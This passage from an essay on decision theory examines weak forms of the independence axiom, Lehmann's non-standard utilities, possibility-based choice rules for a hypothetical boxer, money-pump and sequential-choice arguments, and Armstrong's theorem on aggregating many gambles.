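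The agent has some choice about which additions to neglect. Suppose the boxer ranks every set that contains the injury at the bottom and ranks all other sets by their best outcome. This rule satisfies weak independence. If two sets are both free of injury, adding the injury makes them tie, and adding anything else never reverses their order. If only one is free of injury, it stays at least as good whatever we add. The boxer now responds to a chance at the title when she was sure of a comfortable career, and to a risk of injury when she had none. But she still doesn't care whether the title is certain or just possible when the only other possible outcome is the comfortable career, and once injury is possible she ignores every other outcome.

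Giving up completeness removes the conflict. Kannai and Peleg describe a partial ranking on which S is at least as good as T when S's best member is at least as good as T's best and S's worst is at least as good as T's worst. It satisfies both of their conditions and weak independence. It does not rank {A, C} against {B}, the comparison that caused the conflict.

### Lehmann's focus on the main issue

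Support-only rules ignore all differences in probability. The computer scientist Daniel Lehmann weakened independence for a more modest purpose, to let an agent focus on the main issue and neglect side issues. In his first example, one ticket gives you a week in Hawaii with probability p and otherwise nothing. A second ticket gives you the same chance of the trip and otherwise a copy of your favourite magazine. You like the magazine better than nothing, so strict independence requires you to prefer the second ticket. Lehmann thinks that a rational buyer who is focused on Hawaii may be indifferent between the two.

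His other example concerns a patient who will die within weeks unless she has surgery, which leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. She prefers a few weeks of life to immediate death, but she may value the long life so highly that she would choose surgery at any positive chance of success. These preferences violate continuity. Lehmann notes that Pascal's wager has the same structure, with eternal bliss in place of the long life.

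Lehmann represents both agents with non-standard utilities, but he changes when one utility counts as larger than another. For positive x and y, x is "qualitatively larger" than y if (x − y)/x is positive and not infinitesimal. If ε is a positive infinitesimal, 1 + ε is not qualitatively larger than 1, but 2ε is qualitatively larger than ε, because the difference is half of 2ε. In a shorter paper, *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, he gives the trip a utility of 1 and the magazine a utility of ε. The tickets are then worth p and p + (1 − p)ε, so they tie, but the magazine by itself is still better than getting nothing.

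The axioms behind this theory depend on a relation that he calls overriding. Lottery a overrides lottery b if a ≻ b and, for every lottery b′ worse than b and every weight p strictly between 0 and 1,

pb + (1 − p)a ~ pb′ + (1 − p)a.

If a is one of the two prizes, in other words, the agent doesn't care whether the other is b or something worse. Hawaii overrides the magazine. Lehmann keeps completeness and transitivity and adds three axioms, here in the notation of the earlier sections:

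- A′2: if a ≻ b and c does not override a, then pa + (1 − p)c ≻ pb + (1 − p)c for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- A′3: if a ≻ b ≻ c, then pa + (1 − p)c ≻ b for some p strictly between 0 and 1.
- A″3: if a ≻ b ≻ c and a does not override b, then b ≻ pa + (1 − p)c for some p strictly between 0 and 1.

A′2 is strict independence with an exception for overriding. The other two are the halves of the Archimedean axiom, and the second has a similar exception. When c overrides a, the two mixtures tie by definition, so a preference can disappear but not reverse. Lehmann also proves that his axioms preserve ties. An agent who satisfies the axioms therefore satisfies weak independence.

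His representation theorem covers any finitely generated set of lotteries, such as all lotteries over a finite number of outcomes. Preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and the three axioms if and only if there is a linear utility function u, with non-negative and possibly non-standard values, such that a is better than b exactly when u(a) is qualitatively larger than u(b). The proof sorts the lotteries into finitely many classes, with lotteries in a higher class overriding those in a lower one. No lottery overrides another in the same class, so the ordinary axioms hold within each class and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives real-valued utilities. Multiplying these by 1 in the top class, an infinitesimal ε in the next, ε² in the one below, and so on, keeps the classes infinitely far apart.

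Unlike a lexicographic agent, Lehmann's agent doesn't use secondary criteria to break ties on the main one. Preferences that fit both the lexicographic theory and Lehmann's satisfy strict independence. Nothing then overrides a lottery unless that lottery is among the worst available, so the exception in A″3 never applies. The full Archimedean axiom therefore holds, and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

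### Worst cases with probabilities

The support-only worst-case rule ranks a 1% risk of injury and a certain injury equally, which few cautious people would accept. Lehmann's method of comparison gives a better version of this rule. Let the worst outcome have a utility of −1, the next worst −ε, the next −ε², and so on. (Lehmann's formula numbers the exponents in reverse, which would give the best outcome the lowest utility.) For negative numbers, x is qualitatively larger than y when −y is qualitatively larger than −x.

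For the boxer, injury (C) is worth −1, a comfortable career (B) −ε and the title (A) −ε². A 10% risk of injury with the title otherwise is worth −0.1 − 0.9ε², which is better than any lottery with a 20% risk of injury. But it only ties with a 10% risk of injury and a comfortable career otherwise, because −0.1 − 0.9ε² and −0.1 − 0.9ε differ by an infinitesimal proportion. The agent compares only the worst possible outcomes and, if these are the same, their probabilities.

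Lehmann's theorem doesn't cover this rule, which needs a negative scale. The rule violates A′2. The boxer prefers A to B, and C can't override A because it isn't better than A. A′2 therefore requires ½A + ½C to be better than ½B + ½C, but the two tie. The theorem does apply to the reverse preferences, those of a best-case agent who wants the best possible outcome and then the highest chance of it.

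### Testing the possibility rule again

Lehmann's axioms allow some new ties, but they still rule out the possibility rule because it produces a tie that A′2 forbids. Let a = c = A and b = B in A′2. The rule prefers A to B, and A can't override itself, because overriding requires a strict preference. A′2 therefore requires certain A to be better than an even chance of A or B, but the possibility rule ranks them equally.

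We proved earlier that strict independence excludes every support-only rule that ranks some lottery a above some lottery b. The same proof works for A′2. It mixes each of a and b with m = ½a + ½b, and m can't override a because A′2 with c = a implies that a is better than m.

Lehmann's agent may neglect a consolation prize but must still consider how likely it is to win the main prize. To allow the possibility rule again, we have to compare utilities even more coarsely, treating two as equal whenever they have the same order of magnitude, meaning that neither is infinitely larger than the other. Suppose A is worth 1 and B and C are each worth an infinitesimal ε. Then every lottery with a positive chance of A has the same order of magnitude as 1, and every other lottery is worth ε, which gives Armstrong's rule. If C is worth ε² instead, we get the best-possible-outcome rule.

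The table compares the same utilities (1 for A, ε for B and ε² for C) in three ways. The first counts every difference, however small, and yields the lexicographic boxer.

| First lottery and second lottery | Every difference | Lehmann | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% A, 1% C and 1% A, 99% C | first is better | first is better | tie |
| ½A + ½B and ½A + ½C | first is better | tie | tie |
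| B for certain and C for certain | first is better | first is better | first is better |
| One in a billion A, otherwise C, and B for certain | first is better | first is better | first is better |

Lehmann's boxer is the opposite of the boxer with the possibility-dependent tie-break. She cares about the difference between a comfortable career and an injury only if she has no chance of the title.

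### Should a rational agent ignore the consolation prize?

Lehmann claims only that we can't dismiss such preferences outright as irrational. His best argument adds a third ticket, with the same chance of a week in Paris and otherwise nothing. Suppose you have thought for a long time about the two trips and found them equally good. By independence, the Hawaii ticket with the magazine is then better than the Paris ticket, so the magazine is enough to break the tie. Other writers have used similar cases to argue that indifference isn't transitive, but Lehmann keeps transitivity by treating the magazine as irrelevant.

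But another explanation of why the magazine shouldn't settle the matter is that you never found the two cities exactly equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who can't rank a military career against the priesthood, and still can't when the military salary is slightly higher. That person still prefers the higher salary to the lower one. In the same way, you can prefer Hawaii with the magazine to Hawaii without it and be unable to rank either against Paris. The example then counts against completeness and gives no reason to be indifferent to a free magazine.

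Limited attention is also a weak defence, because it explains why a buyer might overlook the consolation prize but not why she should remain indifferent once she notices it. The second ticket costs no more, gives the same chance of the trip, and leaves her better off if she loses. She can also focus on Hawaii without treating the magazine's value as infinitesimal. If the magazine has a utility of 0.000001 and the trip a utility of 1, she will never give up a noticeable chance of the trip for the magazine, but she will take the magazine when it is free.

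Lehmann's theory is easier to work with than lexicographic utility when the agent has to form its own probabilities, as in the framework of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. Lehmann's axioms and two additional ones then yield a single ordinary probability for each state of the world, whereas subjective probabilities have to be matrices in the lexicographic theory of Irving LaValle and Peter Fishburn. But this advantage doesn't make indifference to free improvements any more reasonable.

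The indifference also extends well beyond magazines. Suppose the boxer has a one in a billion chance of the title whatever she does. Under Lehmann's theory, she is then indifferent between having a comfortable career and suffering a crippling injury in the other 99.9999999% of cases. As Armstrong observed, almost anything has some chance of happening, so outside a simplified model she would never have a reason to avoid the injury for its own sake.

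## Sequences of gambles and pre-commitment

So far the boxer has faced a single choice between lotteries. Most arguments that rationality requires independence involve an agent who makes several choices, with chance events in between, and who acts against its own interests if it violates the axiom. Whether an agent with a possibility rule does so depends on whether it applies the rule to each choice separately or to all the choices it will ever make, taken together.

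### Choices and plans

A decision tree is a diagram of a sequence of gambles. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, at a chance node each branch has a known probability, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it may reach. Once the agent has settled on a plan, only chance affects the outcome, so each plan amounts to one lottery.

An agent can compare the lotteries that all its plans give at the start and carry out the best plan. Or it can decide as it goes along, comparing at each choice node only the lotteries still open to it. If its preferences satisfy full independence, both methods give the same answer. Suppose the agent will face a choice between a and b with probability p, and will get c otherwise. Its two plans give the lotteries pa + (1 − p)c and pb + (1 − p)c, and under full independence it ranks these in the same order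 as a and b.

The methods can differ for the would-be contender, and Armstrong's wording suggests how. His agent acts so that at some point there *will have been* a chance of the title. Suppose the boxer fights for the title at 25 and loses. She can retire if her rule is that there must have been a chance at some point, but if her rule is that there must be a chance from now on, she has to find another title fight each time she loses. Before the first fight, both rules require the same of her.

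Armstrong's score applies to the lottery of the whole plan. "Fight once, then retire" and "fight until you win" both score 1, which fits the rule about having had a chance.

### The price of changing her mind

Suppose the boxer ranks lotteries first by whether the title is possible, and breaks ties by expected money. A coin is about to land. If it lands heads, she gets the title. If it lands tails, she can *try*, which costs $10 and gives her a 0.1% chance of the title, or *stop*, which gives her $10 and no chance of the title.

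At the start, the boxer could win the title under either plan, so she chooses between them on money. The plan to try has an expected cost of ½ × $10 = $5 and the plan to stop has an expected gain of $5, so she prefers the plan to stop by $10. But if the coin lands tails, she can win the title only by trying, so she will try if she decides as she goes along.

If she foresees this, she would pay up to $10 in advance to bind herself to stop. Decision theorists call an agent naive if it doesn't foresee its change of mind, sophisticated if it foresees the change and plans around it, and resolute if it sticks to its original plan. The table assumes that binding costs $9.

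| How she chooses | What she does | Chance of the title | Expected money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to stop, then tries on tails | 50.05% | −$5 |
| Sophisticated | Pays $9 to bind herself, then stops on tails | 50% | −$4 |
| Resolute | Plans to stop, then stops on tails | 50% | +$5 |

A promoter can exploit the sophisticated boxer. Suppose she already holds a ticket that gives her the title on heads and $10 on tails. The promoter tells her that if the coin lands tails, he will offer her the 0.1% chance in return for the $10 and another $10, but that he will go away if she pays him $9 now. She knows she would accept the later offer, so she pays him. If she had turned down both offers, she would have been $9 richer whichever way the coin landed. This is a numerical version of what Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

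The tie-break causes the problem. On tails the boxer ranks trying above stopping, but when she mixes each option half and half with the title, she ranks stopping higher. This reversal violates even weak independence. Armstrong's rule without a tie-break never reverses a preference. Under it the two plans tie, and the boxer loses nothing she cares about by trying on tails.

No finite tree can make a boxer with the pure rule act against her own ranking of plans. If some plan makes the title possible, she can keep it possible by choosing, at each node, an option from which she can still win it. This holds because weak independence, together with completeness and transitivity, guarantees that replacing part of a plan with something at least as good from that point on never makes the whole plan worse.

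### Waiting forever

In an infinite decision tree, however, the boxer's rule can permit every step of a plan that it ranks at the bottom. Suppose she can make one attempt at the title, with a 0.1% chance of success, in any year she likes, and she never runs out of years. Waiting a year and then trying keeps the title possible, so it is always as good as trying now. But if she waits every year, she has no chance of winning it. If she also receives a dollar for each year she waits, and her rule uses money to break ties, each later attempt is better than the one before, so no plan is best.

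This alone is not a strong objection to the rule, because people with ordinary preferences can face similar problems. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson imagines an exploiter who offers you more and more money in an endless series of trades. You can stop at any point and keep your winnings, but if you accept every trade, you must give everything back and pay a fee. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems to have a reason to accept each trade. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require you to accept them all, because if you predicted that you would accept them all, you would refuse the first.

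The same reasoning helps the boxer. If she predicts that she will wait every year, waiting this year leaves her no chance, so her rule requires her to try now. The rule therefore can't require her to wait forever. To show that the rule doesn't permit waiting forever either, she needs a more cautious principle that Gustafsson also proposes: an option is irrational if some permitted way of continuing from it ends worse than anything the alternative permits.

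The possibility rule does worse than expected utility when the opportunity may disappear. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that her career ends before the next attempt. If she tries this year, her chance of the title is one in 1,000. If she plans to try in forty years, it is about one in 68,000. An expected utility maximiser who wants the title and gains nothing by waiting would try at once, but the possibility rule ranks the two plans equally. As the delay grows, her chance approaches zero while her score stays at 1. The score drops to 0 only if she waits forever, and mixture continuity rules out this kind of jump.

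Under the pure rule, she can solve the problem by binding herself to a date, such as the third year. This takes very little resolve because she won't prefer to wait when the third year comes, so she only needs a policy of following her plan unless she prefers to deviate. But if she gets a dollar for every year she waits, there is no best date to bind herself to.

### Gustafsson's argument from sequences

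The boxer's $10 problem has the same structure as Gustafsson's sequential dominance argument for independence. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, but prefers a gamble that gives b with probability p and c otherwise to one that gives a with probability p and c otherwise. With probability p, the agent will get to choose between a and b, and otherwise it will get c.

Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle he calls prospect guidance, under which, at every point it may reach, an agent must not follow a plan if it prefers the prospect of another available plan. Before the chance event, the agent prefers the plan to choose b, so it must not follow the plan to choose a. At the choice node it prefers a, so it must not choose b. But it has to choose one of them, so it can't comply with the principle. Gustafsson's other premise is that rational preferences don't force an agent to violate a requirement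 of rationality in any possible situation. The agent's preferences are therefore irrational.

One might object that the agent chooses nothing at a chance node, so it doesn't choose a plan there. Gustafsson answers that the plan is still about later choices. We could also add an earlier choice between facing the tree and receiving a's mixture.

With slightly stronger assumptions, a similar argument applies to the preferences that Allais described. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice such a person will face, and they would pay a dollar to get their preferred option in either one. Before the toss, their preferred options give them a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance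 of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The two options they turn down give exactly the same chances, so they are paying a dollar for a lottery they could have had for free.

#### Which forms of independence it supports

The two premises about the single choice between a and b support only a ban on reversals. This is weaker than weak independence, because it lets ties disappear. To rule out new ties and lost ties as well, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and two further premises:

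- If a is better than b, a version of a with slightly worse outcomes is still better than b.
- If we replace some outcomes of a lottery with better ones, at the same probabilities, and leave the others at least as good, the new lottery is better.

He uses these premises to turn ties into reversals. Suppose a is better than b, but their mixtures with c tie. If we make a slightly worse but still better than b, then by the second premise its mixture also becomes worse, so it is now worse than b's mixture. This is a reversal, so the earlier argument applies. A similar step deals with lost ties, so the extended argument supports full independence.

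Against the pure possibility rule, however, this extension adds nothing. The rule ranks a guaranteed title and an even chance of the title or an injury equally. Replacing the injury with the title improves an outcome without improving the lottery, which violates the second premise directly. Anyone who accepts that premise can reject the rule without considering a sequence of gambles, and anyone who keeps the rule will reject the premise. (The rule violates the first premise too, since without the tie-break there is no slightly worse version of the title.)

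### Hammond's argument from behaviour

In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, the economist Peter Hammond derives independence from three axioms about what an agent does in decision trees. He first made the argument in 1988.

1. The agent's behaviour is defined in almost every finite decision tree.
2. The agent behaves the same way at a choice node whether that node and what follows it form the whole tree or part of a larger one.
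3. The lotteries that the agent's behaviour can lead to depend only on which lotteries the tree makes available, and not on the tree's shape.

Hammond proves that such behaviour reveals complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. Independence follows from a tree in which, with probability p, the agent gets to choose between a and b, and otherwise gets c. By the second axiom, the agent may choose a in this tree exactly when it may choose a from a and b alone. By the third, it may choose a in the tree exactly when it may choose the mixture of a and c over the mixture of b and c in a direct choice. So a is at least as good as b if and only if a's mixture with c is at least as good as b's, which is full independence.

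Hammond's argument applies to the pure possibility rule without any premise about improved outcomes. Suppose that on tails the boxer can choose between a shot at the title and a comfortable career, and that on heads she gets the title. The two plans tie, so by the third axiom she may follow either. If she faced the tails choice alone, she would have to take the shot. By the second axiom she must therefore take it in the larger tree as well, which contradicts the third. But nobody can exploit this inconsistency to take money from her. The argument counts against her only if an agent who finds two plans equally good must be willing to carry out either. That requirement is harder to defend than a ban on paying for what one already has.

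#### Branches with zero probability

The word "almost" in the first axiom excludes chance nodes with a branch of probability zero. If Hammond allowed them, his axioms would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries. If the agent faces a choice between a and b with probability zero and gets c otherwise, both plans are the same lottery, c, so the agent may follow either. By the second axiom, it may then choose either a or b when it faces them alone. Since a and b could be any lotteries, this holds for every pair.

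Hammond thinks the restriction is excusable for a single agent, because there is no good reason to keep zero-probability branches in the tree. In game theory there is a reason to keep them, because we check that players are in equilibrium by asking what would happen if one of them deviated, and in equilibrium a deviation has probability zero.

Hammond (1997) shows in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games* that specifying what the agent would believe if the impossible happened isn't enough to repair the problem. Suppose a first chance event leads to a second one with probability 1 and to outcome c with probability 0. The second leads to outcome a with probability 1 and to outcome b with probability 0. If we then learn that a didn't happen, these probabilities don't determine how likely b is compared with c, because both required an event with probability 0.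 We therefore can't reduce the compound lottery to a single one.

Hammond replaces the zeros with infinitesimal probabilities, which can be multiplied and compared. If c has probability ε and b has probability ε² at its own node, c is infinitely more likely than b. If both have probability ε, they are almost equally likely. He uses the smallest number system with ordinary arithmetic that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal, because he finds the full hyperreal numbers too rich and hard to interpret. Two plans that differ only on a branch of probability ε are now different lotteries, so the argument for universal indifference no longer works. The three axioms again imply independence.

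Hammond completes the theory with two assumptions. The first is that when a tree with infinitesimals differs only infinitesimally from an ordinary tree, the agent's behaviour in it may narrow down what is acceptable in the ordinary tree but may not contradict it. The second is that continuity holds as usual for trees with ordinary probabilities. The agent then compares expected utilities at the level of ordinary probabilities, breaks ties at the level of ε, and so on. These levels belong to the probabilities, not to the utilities as in the lexicographic preferences of Hausner's theorem. Hammond's theory has only one utility function, so no ordinary outcome is infinitely better than another.

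This repair leaves open whether an infinitesimal chance of the title counts under the possibility rule. If it does, the rule is nearly empty, as Armstrong found it is in the real world. If it doesn't, the conflict between plans and choices returns, because a 0.1% chance of the title on a branch of probability ε counts once the boxer reaches that branch, but at the start it is only a 0.001ε chance and doesn't count.

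### Sequences and continuity

Neither Gustafsson's argument nor Hammond's supports continuity. The lexicographic boxer satisfies full independence, so she always wants to carry out her own plans. Hammond has to add continuity as a separate condition to derive expected utility. Gustafsson's premise about slightly worse outcomes concerns small changes in outcomes, while continuity concerns small changes in probabilities. A lexicographic agent whose lowest priority is money can satisfy that premise.

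In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson offers a different argument for continuity. An agent who violates it by valuing the title infinitely more than money will pay a fixed sum, say $10, for a ticket with an arbitrarily small chance of winning the title. The seller is almost certain to keep the $10 and give nothing in return. In the mirror-image case, the agent pays a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk.

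Gustafsson calls this almost a money-pump argument, and he concedes that the principle behind it may be less plausible than the ban on ordinary exploitation. The buyer does get a chance of something she values infinitely more than her $10. He replies that she should then be willing to pay any finite amount for any increase in that chance, however small, which seems fanatical. That may be right, but it is an objection to her values and doesn't show that she defeats her own ends.

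The lexicographic boxer keeps buying tickets as long as they are on sale. A boxer who follows the possibility rule and judges whole plans buys at most one, because one ticket already makes the title possible. If she instead judges at each point by what is still possible, she buys another ticket after every losing draw. But if she knows that there will be another ticket, she skips the present one, since the title is possible without it. She therefore buys only the last ticket if she knows which one it is, and again waits forever if there is no last ticket.

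### Keeping to the plan

The resolute boxer in the table did better than the other two by her own initial ranking. Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent assesses the whole decision tree at the start, adopts the best plan and carries it out without re-evaluating the remaining options. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on agents who look ahead, if the exploiter is persistent, but accepts that a resolute chooser can't be exploited.

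Resolute choice violates Hammond's second axiom. On tails, the resolute boxer takes the $10 because of what would have happened on heads, but she would try if the choice between trying and stopping were the whole tree.

Updateless decision theory, which grew out of discussions on the website LessWrong in 2009, has the same effect. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation, and judges it as if it had not yet observed anything. It therefore still counts possibilities that its observations have ruled out. After seeing tails, the boxer still counts the heads branch, where she has the title, so the title is possible under either policy and she takes the $10. Armstrong had in mind both updateless agents and agents who can bind themselves.

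#### What happens at the moment of choice

Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that resolute choice is plausible only until someone explains how it works. For example, if the coin lands tails, the boxer would rather have the 0.1% chance than the $10 she had planned to take.

If she takes the $10 anyway, she acts against her own preference at the moment of choice. Gustafsson argues that on tails it no longer matters whether following the plan is better than never having adopted it, because her alternative to the $10 is now a prospect she likes better.

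If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she now wants the $10, she avoids being exploited by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. He counts this as a success for the money-pump argument.

She might instead be unable to deviate once she has adopted the plan, but then making the later choice impossible is another option at the start and belongs in the decision tree. She may also have to pay for it, which is how the promoter made his $9. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that can bind itself for free, as Armstrong assumed, but such an agent faces a different tree from the one in the argument.

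Finally, she might care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, so that "$10, having kept to the plan" and "$10" are different outcomes. Gustafsson finds this preference irrational because her reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed, and having once adopted it is not in itself a reason to follow it now.

The boxer who wants to have had a chance has a better answer than any of these. If the coin lands tails, she doesn't want to try again because she has already had a chance, so she neither acts against a preference nor changes one. But she then treats losing after a real chance as a different outcome from never having had one, so she no longer violates independence.

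### The current dispute

Ihor Kendiukhov revived the debate on 8 March 2026 with a LessWrong post, *On The Independence Axiom*, which compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate and recommends giving up expected utility theory altogether. His main argument starts from Hammond's result that an agent must satisfy independence if it follows through on its plans and judges each choice only by what is still possible. He argues that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, because an agent can follow through on its plans without judging choices that way.

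This much is correct, and several of his critics accept it. They dispute how much follows.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to a claim that sophisticated choosers are also safe from money pumps. On the usual definition, an agent falls for a money pump if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free, as the boxer does in paying the promoter $9. Kendiukhov agreed and added a note to the post. Thornley also pointed out that the post hadn't addressed Gustafsson's case against resolute choice.

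Kendiukhov replied with an example from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time. He says such an agent has fixed preferences about its whole trajectory, so it neither acts against them nor revises them. A commenter answered that an agent who satisfies independence also sticks to its plans. Kendiukhov would need a case in which the agent follows its plan even though a fresh look at the remaining options favours deviating. The boxer's $10 choice is such a case, but it does not make violating independence look attractive.

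Another reader doubted that the growth maximiser violates independence, since it seems to choose like someone who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth. Kendiukhov answers that the two choose differently when gains add up instead of compounding, because the growth maximiser then becomes risk-neutral. The shared part of two gambles can therefore change how it ranks them. The disagreement remained unresolved in the thread.

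Kendiukhov also draws on a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every argument for utility that he knows of assumes an agent stops caring about the worlds its observations have ruled out. Garrabrant concluded that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to abandon utility theory. One critic of Kendiukhov replies that an updateless agent can still satisfy independence when it chooses between policies, in which case it maximises expected utility over them. Updatelessness therefore removes one reason to satisfy independence but gives no reason to violate it.

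In 2012, Benja Fallenstein defended independence without appealing to exploitation. Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner that chooses once, among complete plans for every situation. If one result of an experiment would make an option look better to you, and the other would make it look no worse, you should already think better of the option. The boxer who might receive the title from the authorities violates this principle. If they don't award it, she considers swapping her comfortable career for a shot at the title an improvement, and if they do, the swap makes no difference. Yet beforehand she is indifferent. Kendiukhov accepts that the argument works for a reasoner who surveys all possible histories at once, but denies that this is the right ideal for an agent living through them in time. This reply is awkward for the possibility rule, because Armstrong assumed an agent that makes a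 single decision for all time.

Immunity to exploitation is only a weak reason to favor a decision rule, because resolute choice can protect people with almost any preferences. The academic who ranked three posts in a circle could also keep his $60 by resolving at the start to refuse all the dean's offers.

Pre-commitment also doesn't help the boxer when she faces a single choice. Suppose she can have the title and $1 for certain, or toss a coin that gives her the title and no money on heads, and $100 without the title on tails. The title is possible either way, so she breaks the tie by average money and chooses the toss, which pays $50 on average. But she would rather have the title and $1 than either outcome of the toss.

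## Many gambles taken together: a continuity condition in place of independence

Almost everyone faces more than one gamble in a lifetime. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong (2009) argued that, because of this, an agent that need not satisfy independence will still come close to maximising expected utility, provided that it judges all its gambles as a whole. He kept completeness, transitivity and solvability, and replaced independence with two conditions on how an agent may respond to risk.

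### The two conditions

Both conditions use a lottery's mean and its standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), which measures how far results typically lie from the mean. Armstrong calculates both from utilities, so he has to assume a utility function from the start.

- Standard deviation bound: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every μ > 0, any lottery with mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ is better than (1 − ε)μ for certain.
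- Not risk loving: any lottery with mean μ > 0 is at most as good as μ for certain.

The first is a continuity condition near certainty. A 99.999% chance of £1 is almost the same as £1, so an agent should value it at almost £1. The agent can choose any positive δ, however small, to set how small a lottery's standard deviation must be for the condition to apply, but the same δ has to work for every mean. A certain amount is a lottery with a standard deviation of zero, so the bound also implies that more utility for certain is better than less.

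Suppose an agent values each lottery at its mean minus half its standard deviation. It satisfies the bound with δ = 2ε, and it is not risk loving, because it never values a lottery above its mean. But it violates even weak independence. An even chance of +11 or −9 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, so the agent values this gamble at 1 − 5 = −4 and prefers getting nothing. If we mix each option half and half with an even chance of winning or losing 1,000, the gamble barely increases the standard deviation, and the agent prefers the mixture that contains it.

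### Ten thousand gambles

Armstrong's theorem is about adding gambles, which is different from mixing them. A mixture gives the agent one gamble or the other, while a sum gives it the results of both. He also assumes that the gambles are statistically independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. This assumption is unrelated to the independence axiom.

Suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n independent gambles, all with mean β > 0 and standard deviations below some fixed K. The theorem is that, for any ε > 0, if n is large enough, the agent must accept at least a fraction 1 − ε of them.

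1. Let Y be the total from accepting every gamble. Its mean is nβ. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent gambles add up, so Y's variance is below nK² and its standard deviation is below K√n.
2. Take the δ that the bound provides for ε. Since nβ grows faster than K√n, the standard deviation of Y falls below δnβ once n exceeds (K/βδ)². From then on, Y is better than (1 − ε)nβ for certain.
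3. Suppose the agent refuses more than εn of the gambles. What remains has a mean below (1 − ε)nβ. Since the agent is not risk loving, this is at most as good as its mean for certain, and therefore worse than Y.

So the agent can't choose any plan that refuses more than εn gambles. If the means differ but all exceed β, the same proof shows that the means of the accepted gambles must add up to at least 1 − ε of the total for all the gambles offered.

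The table applies this to the gamble of +11 or −9. The last column gives the value for the agent that subtracts half the standard deviation.

| Gambles | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss | Worst total | Mean minus half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 50% | −9 | −4 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | about 14% | −900 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | below 1 in 10²² | −90,000 | 9,500 |

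For this agent, δ is 0.2 when ε is 10%, so the theorem applies once there are more than 2,500 gambles. The agent must accept at least 9,000 of the 10,000, and in fact it accepts them all. For a more timid agent, whose δ is 0.01 for the same ε, the theorem applies only once there are more than a million gambles. Armstrong's conditions set no upper limit on the number of gambles needed, so there is no finite package that they force every agent to accept.

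### Which condition excludes which rule

An agent who ranks lotteries by their worst outcome looks only at the −90,000, whose probability is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and refuses the whole package. It refuses every smaller selection too, because even a single gamble can lose 9. This agent is not risk loving, since the worst outcome of a lottery is never above its mean, so it must violate the standard deviation bound. Consider a lottery that gives 0 with a probability of one in a million and 100 otherwise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Lowering the chance of 0 makes the standard deviation as small as any δ requires. The bound then requires the agent to prefer the lottery to, say, 49 for certain, but the worst-case rule ranks it no higher than 0 for certain.

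A rule that rejects any chance of falling below a floor fails in the same way. If the floor is 0, we can show this by replacing the 0 in that lottery with −1. The lottery can be as narrow as we like and still have a tiny chance of ending below the floor.

Suppose the agent wants some chance of a total of 100,000 or more. This is the boxer's rule with a large sum in place of the title. The agent is risk loving, because it prefers a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000, otherwise nothing, to the lottery's mean of 0.1 for certain. It also violates the bound, because it is indifferent between 90 for certain and 100 for certain. The best-possible-outcome rule separates the two conditions better, because it violates only "not risk loving". It satisfies the bound because a lottery's best outcome is never below its mean.

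No support-only rule satisfies both conditions. By the bound, a large enough chance of 100 (otherwise 0) is better than 49 for certain. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 (otherwise 0) is no better than 0.0001 for certain, because the agent is not risk loving. The large chance of 100 is therefore better than the one-in-a-million chance, but the two lotteries have the same support.

So a continuity condition excludes the cautious rules, while a ban on loving risk excludes the hopeful ones, including Armstrong's contender. The ban is the less secure of the two, and Armstrong wrote that it could and perhaps should be weaker. One might replace it with a mirror image of the bound, under which a narrow enough lottery with mean μ is worse than (1 + ε)μ for certain. That would still exclude the contender, but the proof of the theorem would no longer work, because a single gamble isn't narrow and the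 agent could therefore prefer one gamble to all 10,000.

The theorem also doesn't show what is wrong with the best-case agent, who accepts all 10,000 gambles just as an expected utility maximiser would. But the best-case agent would also accept 10,000 gambles of +9 or −11, because the total could be 90,000, even though its mean is −10,000. Armstrong's conditions cover only lotteries with positive means, so we have to extend the second condition to all means to forbid this.

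### Aggregation alone does nothing

One might think that the sheer number of gambles brings the agent round. But the worst possible total is the sum of the worst results, so a worst-case agent dislikes 10,000 gambles exactly 10,000 times as much as one. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, found every rule that behaves like this. They considered ways of giving each bounded gamble a number that meet three requirements. A certain amount gets itself as its number, a gamble with at least as good a chance of exceeding every level never gets a lower number, and the numbers of independent gambles add up. All such rules are weighted averages of the quantities

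K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[e^(aX)],

where E stands for the mean, and a can take any value from −∞ to ∞. The limit at a = 0 is the ordinary mean, and the limits at −∞ and ∞ are the worst and best outcomes.

An agent that gives the worst case a weight of just 11% and the mean a weight of 89% therefore has an additive rule. It values one gamble at 0.11 × (−9) + 0.89 × 1 = −0.1 and 10,000 of them at −1,000, so it refuses both.

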